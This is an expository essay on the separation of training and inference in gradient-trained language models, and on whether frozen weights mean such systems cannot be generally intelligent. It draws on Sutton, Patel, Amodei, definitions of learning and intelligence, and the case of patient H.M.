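# Separate learning and inference in gradient-trained AI, and whether the separation rules out general intelligence

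## What training changes and what inference leaves fixed

Large neural networks, including the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two separate phases. In training, a program adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that together determine its output for any input. In inference, people enter questions and the network computes answers, but the weights don't change. Some researchers argue that a system that stops learning when people start using it cannot be generally intelligent. Others reply that such systems already learn during use without changing their weights, or that developers could let the weights keep changing. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how and when the weights change, and of which other parts of the system experience can change.

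Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday to total their company's first-quarter sales. The assistant adds up January to March. The user replies that the company's financial year starts in April. The assistant corrects the total and gets the later quarters right for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation and asks for the first quarter again, and the assistant adds up January to March again.

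### One weight and one step

A network computes its output by multiplying the input numbers by weights, adding the products, applying a simple function to the sums, and repeating this through many layers. Researchers call one run from input to output a forward pass. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again.

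Training needs a number that measures how wrong an output is, the loss. From the loss a program works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

*new w* = *w* − *η* · (d*L*/d*w*)

Here *L* is the loss and *η* is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient descent is the repetition of such steps.

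The smallest possible network has a single weight *w* and predicts *w*·*x* for an input *x*. If *w* is 2 and *x* is 3, the prediction is 6. Suppose the right answer, the target, is 9. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½(6 − 9)² = 4.5. Its gradient is the error times the input, (6 − 9)·3 = −9, which is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05·(−9) = 2.45, and the prediction moves from 6 to 7.35. A second step on the same example brings the prediction to about 8.09 and a third to about 8.50, since every step removes 45% of the remaining error. Larger steps are faster only up to a point. A step size of 0.25 would have moved *w* to 4.25 and the prediction to 12.75, which is further from the target than the original 6.

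Inference does the same multiplication but does not update *w*. Given *x* = 4 after the first training step, the network returns 2.45·4 = 9.8, and *w* stays at 2.45 however many such questions it answers. Telling the network that the answer should have been 12 does not change *w* either, unless a program turns that correction into a loss and takes a gradient step. Likewise, the user's remark about April did not change the model's weights on Monday.

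The step also changed the prediction for *x* = 1 from 2 to 2.45, whether or not 2 was correct, because the model uses the same weight for every input. In a large network, training only on new material can badly damage old abilities in this way. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### From random numbers to a released snapshot

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model starts with random weights and gets its general ability from pretraining on very large collections of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the full training of six openly released models. The largest has about 379 billion weights. Its developers pretrained it to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.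 They then continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. During this stage, they also extended the model's context (the text and other input it can read while producing its next output) to 512,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard sequence for training on human preferences. Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations. They then train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, which does not change the language model's weights. Finally, they train the language model to score well with that reward model.

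Developers do not always keep to this order. For the largest K2-Horizon model, they ran reinforcement learning first, on five separate copies, each for one field such as search or tool use. They then merged the five sets of weights into one, which changed the weights in a few minutes without a gradient step, and finished with fine-tuning on demonstrations aimed at the remaining gaps. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning 8.6. All these stages change the weights of the model that users eventually get, and outsiders can check this for some models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) releases weights from every major training stage, so anyone can load two successive versions and compare them.

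Reinforcement learning makes it hard to describe training as study and inference as action, because the model acts a great deal while it is being trained. It searches, calls tools, fails and succeeds, and it produces each attempt by ordinary forward passes. This counts as training because an update to the model's weights follows. A released model may do the same kinds of things for its users all day without any update to its weights.

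When a developer releases a model, it fixes a copy of the weights, called a snapshot. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and it gives an updated version a new ID. The software around the weights, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks tokens, can still change, and Anthropic notes that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A user who gets slightly different answers from an assistant in June than in May therefore cannot conclude that its weights have changed.

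AI products improve after release mostly because companies replace the models behind them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. In ChatGPT, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 and began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users on July 9. OpenAI trains these models outside the product, but because ChatGPT keeps its name when they change, someone who uses it for a year may well feel that it has been learning from use.

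Monday's correction could reach the weights of a later snapshot, but only if the developer collected the conversation and trained on it. This is possible, since developers repeatedly revise their preference data and reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, but it would not help on Tuesday. This particular fact also does not belong in a model that everyone shares. A single set of weights serves millions of users and has no mechanism for telling them apart, as *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, so a model trained to assume that the fiscal year starts in April would be wrong for every company whose year starts in January.

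### Where Monday's correction can go

An AI system can store what it learns from experience in its weights, in the temporary state it builds up while reading its context, or in an external memory of notes, files or databases. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of all these kinds and finds a trade-off among them. Weights take the most work to update and give the most stable recall. External memory takes less work to update, but the system has to retrieve the right item every time. Information in the context is the quickest to access and the first to be lost.

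Monday's conversation did not change the weights, so Tuesday's session begins with the same ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights either.

The correction changed only the model's temporary state. As a language model reads, it computes intermediate numbers for every token, called keys and values, through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. Once the user has typed the sentence about April, the model computes each new answer from a context that includes that sentence, so it gets the later quarters right without any change to its weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes the KV cache as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only if someone stores it and reuses it across sessions. Hou and colleagues class key-value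 caches as external memory, but the two surveys largely agree if we separate saved caches from unsaved ones. Normally nobody saves the cache, or not for long, and a new conversation starts with none of the old one in its context.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model loses when a conversation is no longer in its context. The study used ten simulated software projects, each a conversation of roughly 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, and put 1,146 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about 7 billion weights. Of these questions, 154 concerned lessons from mistakes made and fixed during the conversation. The model answered 93.0% of those 154 correctly with the whole conversation in its context and 9.1% without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the entire difference came from the context.

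A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the conversations and graded the answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real users, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The gap was narrower for questions about the user's general preferences. The model being tested got 31.8% of these right without seeing any conversation, presumably because many people want the same things, which makes their preferences easier to guess than a specific fact such as a financial year that starts in April.

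Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, found a starker version of the same thing in a small pilot study. The model, which was of an older type, encodes its input into an internal representation, writes its output from that, and discards the representation after every forward pass. It scored zero on a test of recall from earlier conversation until Jeong attached a trained memory.

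External memory survives the end of the session because it sits outside the model. Claude's apparent memory of its users works like this, according to Transformer: the system saves information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. If the assistant had saved a note on Monday that the user's financial year begins in April, and the software had placed that note in Tuesday's context, the first answer on Tuesday would probably have been right. *Memento-Skills* (2026) argues that when the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come in through the input. A note must therefore pass back through the context, and hence through the temporary state, before it can affect an answer. Reopening Monday's conversation has the same effect, because the service saved the text and feeds it in again.

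### What counts as learning

Researchers have disputed the meaning of "learning" since at least the 1930s. *Learning* (Lövdén, Hansson and Voits, 2026) cites a count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Most textbooks define learning as a change in behaviour caused by experience, according to *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013). That definition suits the dispute over frozen weights because it leaves open whether the change in behaviour comes from new weights, the contents of a context or a line in a file.

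The alternative is to define learning by its mechanism. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. Under that definition, no experiment could show that a model with frozen weights learns, so the definition alone settles the question the two sides are arguing about. Lövdén and colleagues object that defining learning in terms of connection weights risks being too narrow to use across different kinds of system. De Houwer similarly argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so a definition tied to storage makes them hard to compare.

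The behavioural definition also has a problem, because learning can occur without an immediate change in behaviour. In what psychologists call latent learning, rats that explore a maze without food show no change at the time, but they find food there faster once an experimenter supplies it. Similarly, a single step of gradient descent can change a model's weights without changing the word it picks. De Houwer and colleagues answer that the change in behaviour may come long after the experience that caused it. Lövdén and colleagues are not satisfied with this answer, and include in their own definition both a change inside the system and a change in what the system could do.

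The opposite worry is that the definition is too broad. A loud bang makes a person jump, but few would call the jump learning. De Houwer and colleagues therefore require a regularity in the environment, meaning something more than a single stimulus at a single moment. Two events that occur together are enough. Monday's correction qualifies on this reading because it was paired with the assistant's wrong answer.

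Definitions of learning differ on how long the change must last. Some textbook definitions require an enduring change, and the assistant's new habit lasted only one conversation. The plain behavioural definition sets no minimum duration, so by that definition the assistant had learned when the year begins by Monday afternoon, even though it no longer retained this on Tuesday.

Whether a system has learned also depends on which system is meant. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) extends the behavioural definition to machines and groups, so the definition can apply to a model alone or to a model together with its files. If the assistant uses a saved note to answer correctly on Tuesday, the assistant as a whole has learned from Monday, but the model run without the note still answers that the year starts in January.

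## The argument from frozen weights, and whether general intelligence requires learning in use

A saved note would have spared the assistant its mistake about the financial year. Some researchers nevertheless think that systems like it lack something no note can supply, and that without it they cannot be generally intelligent. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A generally intelligent agent must gain lasting knowledge and skill from its own experience in use.
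2. Only a change of weights can provide this.
3. Systems trained by gradient descent do not, or cannot, change their weights usefully in use.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that today's frozen models lack general intelligence. The strong conclusion is that no AI trained by gradient descent can have it.

"Do not" supports only the weak conclusion, because it describes how companies run most of their products now, and a company could run them differently next year without giving up gradient descent. The strong conclusion requires "cannot", a claim about every method that uses gradients, including methods nobody has tried yet. It also requires the word "usefully", because anyone who holds a copy of the weights can take a gradient step on Monday's correction. But that step also shifts the model's answers to unrelated questions, as it did for the network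 with a single weight. A defender of the strong conclusion has to show that no method can keep this damage small.

At least one commercial product comes close to being an exception to the claim that AI systems do not learn in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that predicts a programmer's next edit, in *Position*, a paper arguing that systems in use should keep learning. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers treat each accepted or ignored suggestion as a reward, take gradient steps on those rewards, and deploy the new weights, in a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. By the company's own figures, this cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the share that programmers accepted by 28%. The weights still stay fixed during each request, so a sceptic may call this very fast retraining. Behdin and colleagues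 accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, although the system itself could.

### Who holds which version

The argument is older than large language models. Since the 1990s the computer scientist Pei Wang has defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, a system that has stopped adapting is no longer intelligent, however much it can still do. In 2016 Wang and Xiang Li contrasted learning as a computation that ends once it has found a good function with learning as self-organization that continues for as long as the system exists. Frozen models fit the first description. But Wang derives premise 1 from his definition, so the argument will not persuade anyone who defines intelligence differently.

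Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best-known critic of frozen models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel summarises him as arguing that no amount of scaling will be enough because language models cannot learn on the job, and that a new architecture that can will need no special training phase. Sutton also objects that language models learn from records of what people did rather than from the consequences of their own actions, and that they have no goal and therefore no standard by which one reply is better than another. He says that a model in use does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model working on a maths problem often abandons a failing approach and tries another, but Sutton did not accept this as an adjustment to something that had happened in the world.

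Only that last complaint concerns frozen weights. Sutton would still object to a model whose weights kept changing in use if it were still trained to imitate text. His authority therefore supports this argument less than people who quote him tend to assume.

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discuss the separation of learning and use. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks there was never any other kind of learning. When an interviewer points out that assistants build up memories of their users and learn within a context, he replies that the assistants' weights never change. In the interview, he treats premise 2 as too obvious to need an argument. Asked whether changing a few weights would be enough, he points to all the new concepts a network forms during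 training and says this process should continue rather than happen once.

Javed concedes more, which makes his position easier to test. He accepts any amount of pretraining and post-training, and objects only to ending training there. He grants that new context changes a model's state and that the model makes use of the change, but he thinks the weights must still be open to revision. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, so the brain has replaced something it had relied on for decades. The example shows how deep human relearning can go, but it doesn't show what premise 2 requires, which is that a long enough context, or a good enough set of notes, could never achieve the same thing.

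Sutton and Javed claim that language models as now built fall short of general intelligence, but that networks trained with better gradient methods need not. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure they propose, continual backpropagation, keeps gradient descent and adds a steady supply of fresh random units. Javed doubts that anyone could convert an existing model. He expects that developers would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learns how to learn while it learns everything else. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build networks trained with such methods. This is a reason to discount their confidence in the cure, but not much of a reason to doubt their criticism of current models.

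They also accept Cursor Tab as a real case of continual learning, though a clumsy one, since each update pools the behaviour of at least thousands of users. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the shared model should learn. The user whose financial year starts in April has the same problem.

### The saxophone

Patel based his version of the argument on his experience using the models. In his essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), he reports spending over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten. He thinks that would be acceptable from a new employee, who would improve, but the models did not improve.

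Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker's music without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, but Patel says that users have no other way to teach a language model.

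The analogy is persuasive because playing an instrument is hard to put into words, but it is less persuasive for Monday's correction, which fits into one short sentence. Patel acknowledges that a model becomes useful partway through a session, once he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it then loses what it has picked up about his style. Software can compress the session into a summary, but he expects summaries to lose too much outside programming. Even in programming, he found that the assistant Claude Code would undo an optimization they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

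It does not matter to Patel's argument whether the improvement happens in weights or somewhere else. His essay supports premise 1, at least for jobs, and he says that nothing available in mid-2025 did what was needed. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, but gave even odds that some lab would manage it by 2032. His claim is therefore that current models do not learn in the way needed, and his forecast is a guess about how hard the problem is.

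Patel revised the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He notes that AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments in which models rehearse tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. To illustrate the second possibility, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the job contains a hundred other small tasks like this one. He says employers value people because nobody has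 to build a training pipeline for each task.

The dilemma omits the possibility that a system could learn well on the job and still benefit from rehearsing skills beforehand, just as people who learn well on the job still benefit from school. Patel considers a version of this reply, that it is more efficient to teach a common skill once in training than again for every user. He accepts this for using browsers and terminals but says people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

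He also changed his mind about what a solution would do. In June he had expected the value of models to jump suddenly once they could learn continuously. By December he expected slow progress, as there had been with learning from context since GPT-3 in 2020. He thought that rival companies would copy each advance, and that the millionth instance of an AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed. He predicted that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he would then find something else missing. So in the later essay the lack of learning in use is one obstacle among several, and overcoming it would not by itself produce general intelligence.

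### Whether the job needs it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks much of Patel's trouble comes from not trying hard enough. If four rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could put a curated set of such paragraphs into the context at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimization, somebody could explain the reason for it in a comment next to the code, as human programmers do for one another.

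Mowshowitz also thinks the saxophone comparison leaves out the teacher's advantages. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as needed. He adds that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. The skill would then belong to the program, not the model. Whether this answers Patel depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its tools and files, and the behavioural definition of learning doesn't specify which.

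Patel may also be underestimating how much time and money it takes to train people. Mowshowitz notes that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and that in many jobs a new employee loses the employer money for years. A hundred hours spent on a tool is very little by comparison. Mowshowitz still agrees that nobody has solved continual learning. He mainly disputes premise 2, since most of his remedies don't change the weights.

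Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to a different part of the June essay. He suggests that people learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles a reinforcement learning update. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree and thought both were shrinking. If he is right, nothing in principle prevents gradient-trained models from learning on the job, and the strong conclusion fails. He also doubted that learning was the main limit at the time. In mid-2025, models still lost to human programmers who had three hours for a task, which is little time to learn a job.

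In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether AI needs this ability at all. Amodei thinks it may not. He expects most of the benefit to come from two things that already exist. Training provides a breadth of knowledge and skill far beyond any one person's, and models can learn within a context, which he describes as similar to human learning on the job but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He says a context of a million tokens holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. He thinks training and learning within a context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he does not claim to know. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning.

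Amodei's best evidence is programming. A new engineer may take six months to get to know a large codebase, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei rarely hears users complain that the model hasn't been at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is already written down. Amodei took this as support for his view, because reading replaces months of learning when the knowledge is available as text.

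Patel and Amodei both seem right about programming. Whether Patel is right about other work is an empirical question, which depends on how much of what an experienced employee knows is written down, or could be at reasonable cost. A company's accounting calendar obviously could be. Patel's editors have a sense of what his audience likes that probably isn't in any document, and they might struggle to write it down. Amodei's case is also mostly about revenue and usefulness. A system could earn trillions of dollars, as he expects, and still lack an ability that general intelligence requires. Mowshowitz, reviewing the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called Patel "remarkably obsessed with continual learning", but the interview did not settle the issue.

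Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, questions whether each model has to do the learning itself. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he asks readers to imagine an AI company largely run by its own models. Tens of thousands of copies work for customers and report where they fail. Other copies build practice tasks from the reports and train the next version. Each copy has frozen weights, and the whole system may need a thousand times more examples than a person to learn a new job. It could still learn the job sooner than a person, because it collects examples in many places at once. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the system could not learn to win wars this way, because it cannot fight a thousand of them. It would also be a poor way to learn anything that only one user knows.

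### What the definitions require

Patel also wrote in the June essay that people are useful mainly for their ability to learn on a task, not for their raw intelligence. Greenblatt replied that most people count the speed of such learning as part of intelligence. Premise 1 depends on who is right, and the published definitions of general intelligence differ on this point.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

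Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum covers all computable environments with bounded reward and gives simpler ones more weight.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to find out. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, each with two levers. Only the left lever pays in the first environment, and only the right lever pays in the second, at one coin per pull. An agent that always pulls left gets 100 coins from 100 pulls in the first environment and none in the second, an average of 50. An agent that starts with the left lever and switches to the right if the left pays nothing gets 100 coins in the first and 99 in the second, an average of 99.5.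 Its behaviour changes with experience, so it learns by the behavioural definition. Yet it follows one fixed rule throughout and only has to remember the result of its first pull.

Legg and Hutter's definition therefore favors agents that learn in use, but it does not require their weights to change. Formally, their agent is a fixed rule that maps the whole history of its actions and observations to its next action. A frozen network that could read its entire history would fit this description exactly. Real models can read only a limited stretch of that history, which becomes a serious limitation if they run for long enough.

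In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalize. Skill alone does not count, because a developer can produce skill at almost any single task with enough training data. A frozen system that played every known game perfectly but could not learn a new one would score badly. However, Chollet does not require the new skill to last. In the puzzles he published with the definition, a system infers a rule from a few worked examples, applies it and moves on to an unrelated puzzle, so it could forget everything between puzzles without doing any worse.

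*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, proposes a definition that requires lasting learning. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard model from human intelligence testing, it divides cognition into ten abilities and gives each a tenth of the total score. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both got zero for long-term memory storage. A system with no lasting learning could therefore score at most 90%, which would make it close to an AGI under this definition but not an AGI. The equal weights are a choice, and somebody who thinks the other abilities depend on lasting learning would consider 90% far too high.

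Definitions of general intelligence based on economic performance do not mention learning. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December Patel used a stricter threshold, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Whether a system must learn in use to meet these definitions depends on the jobs. If Patel is right that tasks differ from person to person and from day to day, the need for learning comes from the work rather than the definition. Firms might remove that need by reorganizing their work around systems that forget, much as they reorganized factories around electric motors. The threshold has also moved. Patel says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, and he defends revising the definition when such a prediction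 fails.

Premise 1 therefore holds by definition for Wang and for Hendrycks and his co-authors. Chollet requires learning, but learning within a single puzzle can be enough. Legg and Hutter require whatever learning is useful within an agent's life, which in a long life would include a good deal of lasting knowledge. None of them defines intelligence in terms of weight changes, so anyone who adopts one of these definitions still needs an argument for premise 2.

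### A world too large to finish learning

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a reason for premise 1 that does not depend on a definition. As Sutton explains it to Sequoia Capital, the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can hold an accurate model of such a world, so it has to rely on crude approximations. The best approximation for one part of the world will be a bad one elsewhere, so an agent that moves between parts does better if it keeps refitting its approximation to its current surroundings. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems in the world could not model each other, since each is as complex as the other.

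Continued learning does not help with every problem. Behdin and colleagues mention the checkers program that Jonathan Schaeffer and his team completed in 2007, which plays perfectly and could not improve its results by learning more. They argue that most uses of AI are not so limited, partly because a system in use changes its own surroundings. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the driver ends up somewhere else in the city, which changes where drivers are for the next assignment. In 2021 Lyft began using a matching system that updates its estimates from the outcomes of its own decisions, and the company credits it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Surroundings also change for outside reasons, goals change, and situations come up that were not in the training data. Even in a world that never changes, an agent that sees only part of it at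 a time can do better if it keeps adjusting than if it stops.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give this idea a mathematical form. They start from a set of simple agents, called the basis. For a neural network, the basis could be all possible settings of its weights. They describe any more complicated agent as one that switches among members of the basis in response to its experience. Agents that never stop switching are continual learners, while the rest eventually settle on one member. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents for it are continual learners, or, in their informal version, if "the best agents never stop learning".

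Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small experiment. An agent moves around a grid in which walls, rewards and hazards have one of ten arrangements. The arrangement has a one in a thousand chance of changing at every step, and the agent cannot see which one is in force. Two versions of the agent estimate how good each action is in each place, and correct their estimates after every reward. One always uses a step size of 0.1, while the other shrinks its step size towards zero, so that its estimates gradually freeze. The version that kept learning earned more on average over 250 runs. They call this result unsurprising, since they built the environment so that no fixed set of estimates could stay right for long.

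The frozen version lost partly because it had no memory of recent events. A third agent could store ten finished sets of estimates, one for each arrangement, and never change them. It would use its last few rewards to work out which arrangement it is probably in, then apply the matching set. This agent would very likely do well, and its stored numbers would be as frozen as the weights of a released language model. It is a continual learner relative to the basis in the experiment, because it never settles on one set, but relative to a basis that includes agents with such a memory, it has been settled from the start.

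The definition always depends on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, choosing another basis can turn a continual learning problem into an ordinary one. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because designers work with a particular network and limited computing power. A frozen language model has stopped learning if the basis is the possible settings of its weights, but if the basis consists of agents that respond only to the latest message, the same model keeps switching among them for as long as its conversation continues. The definition states precisely what it means never to stop learning, but leaves open whether the learning has to happen in the weights. Behdin and colleagues, who want systems to keep learning after release, accept that learning from context can in principle count as continual, and call it an open question whether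 a limited context is enough in practice.

The big world hypothesis gives a good reason to want agents that keep adapting, but it doesn't establish premise 1 because it is only about which agents perform best. An agent that stopped learning would gradually fall behind an otherwise identical agent that continued, but that wouldn't show that it had never been generally intelligent.

### The patient H.M.

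The case of Henry Molaison comes closer to testing premise 1 than any thought experiment does. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to relieve his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison could no longer form new memories of facts and events in the ordinary way. Researchers called him H.M. until his death in 2008.

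His general abilities survived. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he had scored 112 on an intelligence test in 1955, nearly two years after the operation, slightly above his score before it. He spoke and reasoned normally, remembered his childhood, and could follow a conversation or hold a number in mind while he attended to it. Once his attention moved elsewhere, he usually lost the new information. At the same examination, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster.

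For opponents of premise 1, H.M. is the obvious counterexample. He remembered almost nothing from one day to the next, yet hardly anyone who met him would have denied that he had general intelligence. He resembles the assistant on Tuesday, which had kept everything from its training and nothing from Monday. If we call him generally intelligent, it seems inconsistent to deny general intelligence to a model merely because it forgets.

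Defenders of the premise can answer that H.M. had not stopped learning. In the early 1960s Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days of practice and kept the improvement from one day to the next, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Decades later Brian Skotko and colleagues found that he could attach some new facts to old ones. He had known of polio before his operation, and he was able to learn that the Salk vaccine, which came after it, protects against the disease. Some of the connections in his brain clearly still changed and stayed changed. A language model with frozen weights and no external memory keeps neither new facts nor new skills between sessions.

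A model can also draw on a long conversation until the session ends, whereas H.M. lost new facts within minutes of being distracted. His intelligence depended on 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation. His case shows that a person can lose most of one kind of lasting learning and remain intelligent, but not that a mind could do without every kind, or could have become intelligent without any. Javed could accept all of this, since he allows a model any amount of learning before release.

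H.M.'s working life suggests that learning on the job does matter. In the 1960s he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames at a rehabilitation centre. Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported in 1968 that after six months he could do the work, but could not describe the place, the job or the route he was driven every day. He would have failed Patel's standard of automating knowledge work, and his test score of 112 did not indicate that he would.

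## Whether a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

Premise 2 holds that only a change of weights can give an agent lasting knowledge and skill. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote down a rule that learns although nothing in it ever changes. He asked how likely an event is on the next trial if it has happened *k* times in *n* trials and the observer knows nothing else about it. His answer, the rule of succession, is

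(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

For a coin of unknown bias, the rule initially gives heads a probability of one half. After 8 heads in 10 tosses it gives 9/12, or 0.75, and after 80 heads in 100 it gives about 0.79. The predictions improve with experience, so this is learning by the behavioural definition. Only the two counts that go into the rule change, and they play the same role as a language model's context.

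### Any learner as a fixed rule

A fixed rule can also reproduce a learner that does change its weights. The network with a single weight returned 9.8 for an input of 4 once a gradient step on the pair (3, 9) had moved its weight from 2 to 2.45. A program could instead leave the weight at 2, keep the pair on file and work out the step afresh before every answer:

(2 + 0.05 · (9 − 2·3) · 3) · 4 = 9.8

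Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two apart. After a thousand corrections, the program would replay a thousand steps. What any learning agent does next depends on how it started, what has happened to it since, and perhaps some random numbers. A fixed rule that maps histories to actions (or to probabilities of actions), as in Legg and Hutter's definition, therefore describes the agent's behaviour completely, whether or not the agent rewrites its weights.

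AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is an extreme case of a fixed system that learns from its history. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and it learns only by discarding the programs that conflict with its history. It gives shorter programs more weight and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter writes the whole agent as one expression that determines every action and contains nothing to adjust. He argues that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his fuller account, presents AIXI's universal optimality as a claim he expects to hold, then makes the claim more precise.

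If premise 2 is a claim about what is possible in principle, these examples refute it. They give much less support to the idea that people can build a learner from a frozen language model. AIXI remembers its entire history, whereas a language model reads a limited context. AIXI is also only limit-computable, meaning a program can get closer and closer to its choices without ever confirming that it has reached them, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Finally, Hutter wrote AIXI's rule by hand, but a network has to get its rule from training. Sutton and Javed could therefore accept everything about AIXI and still defend premise 2 for machines that people can build.

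### How training produces a rule that learns

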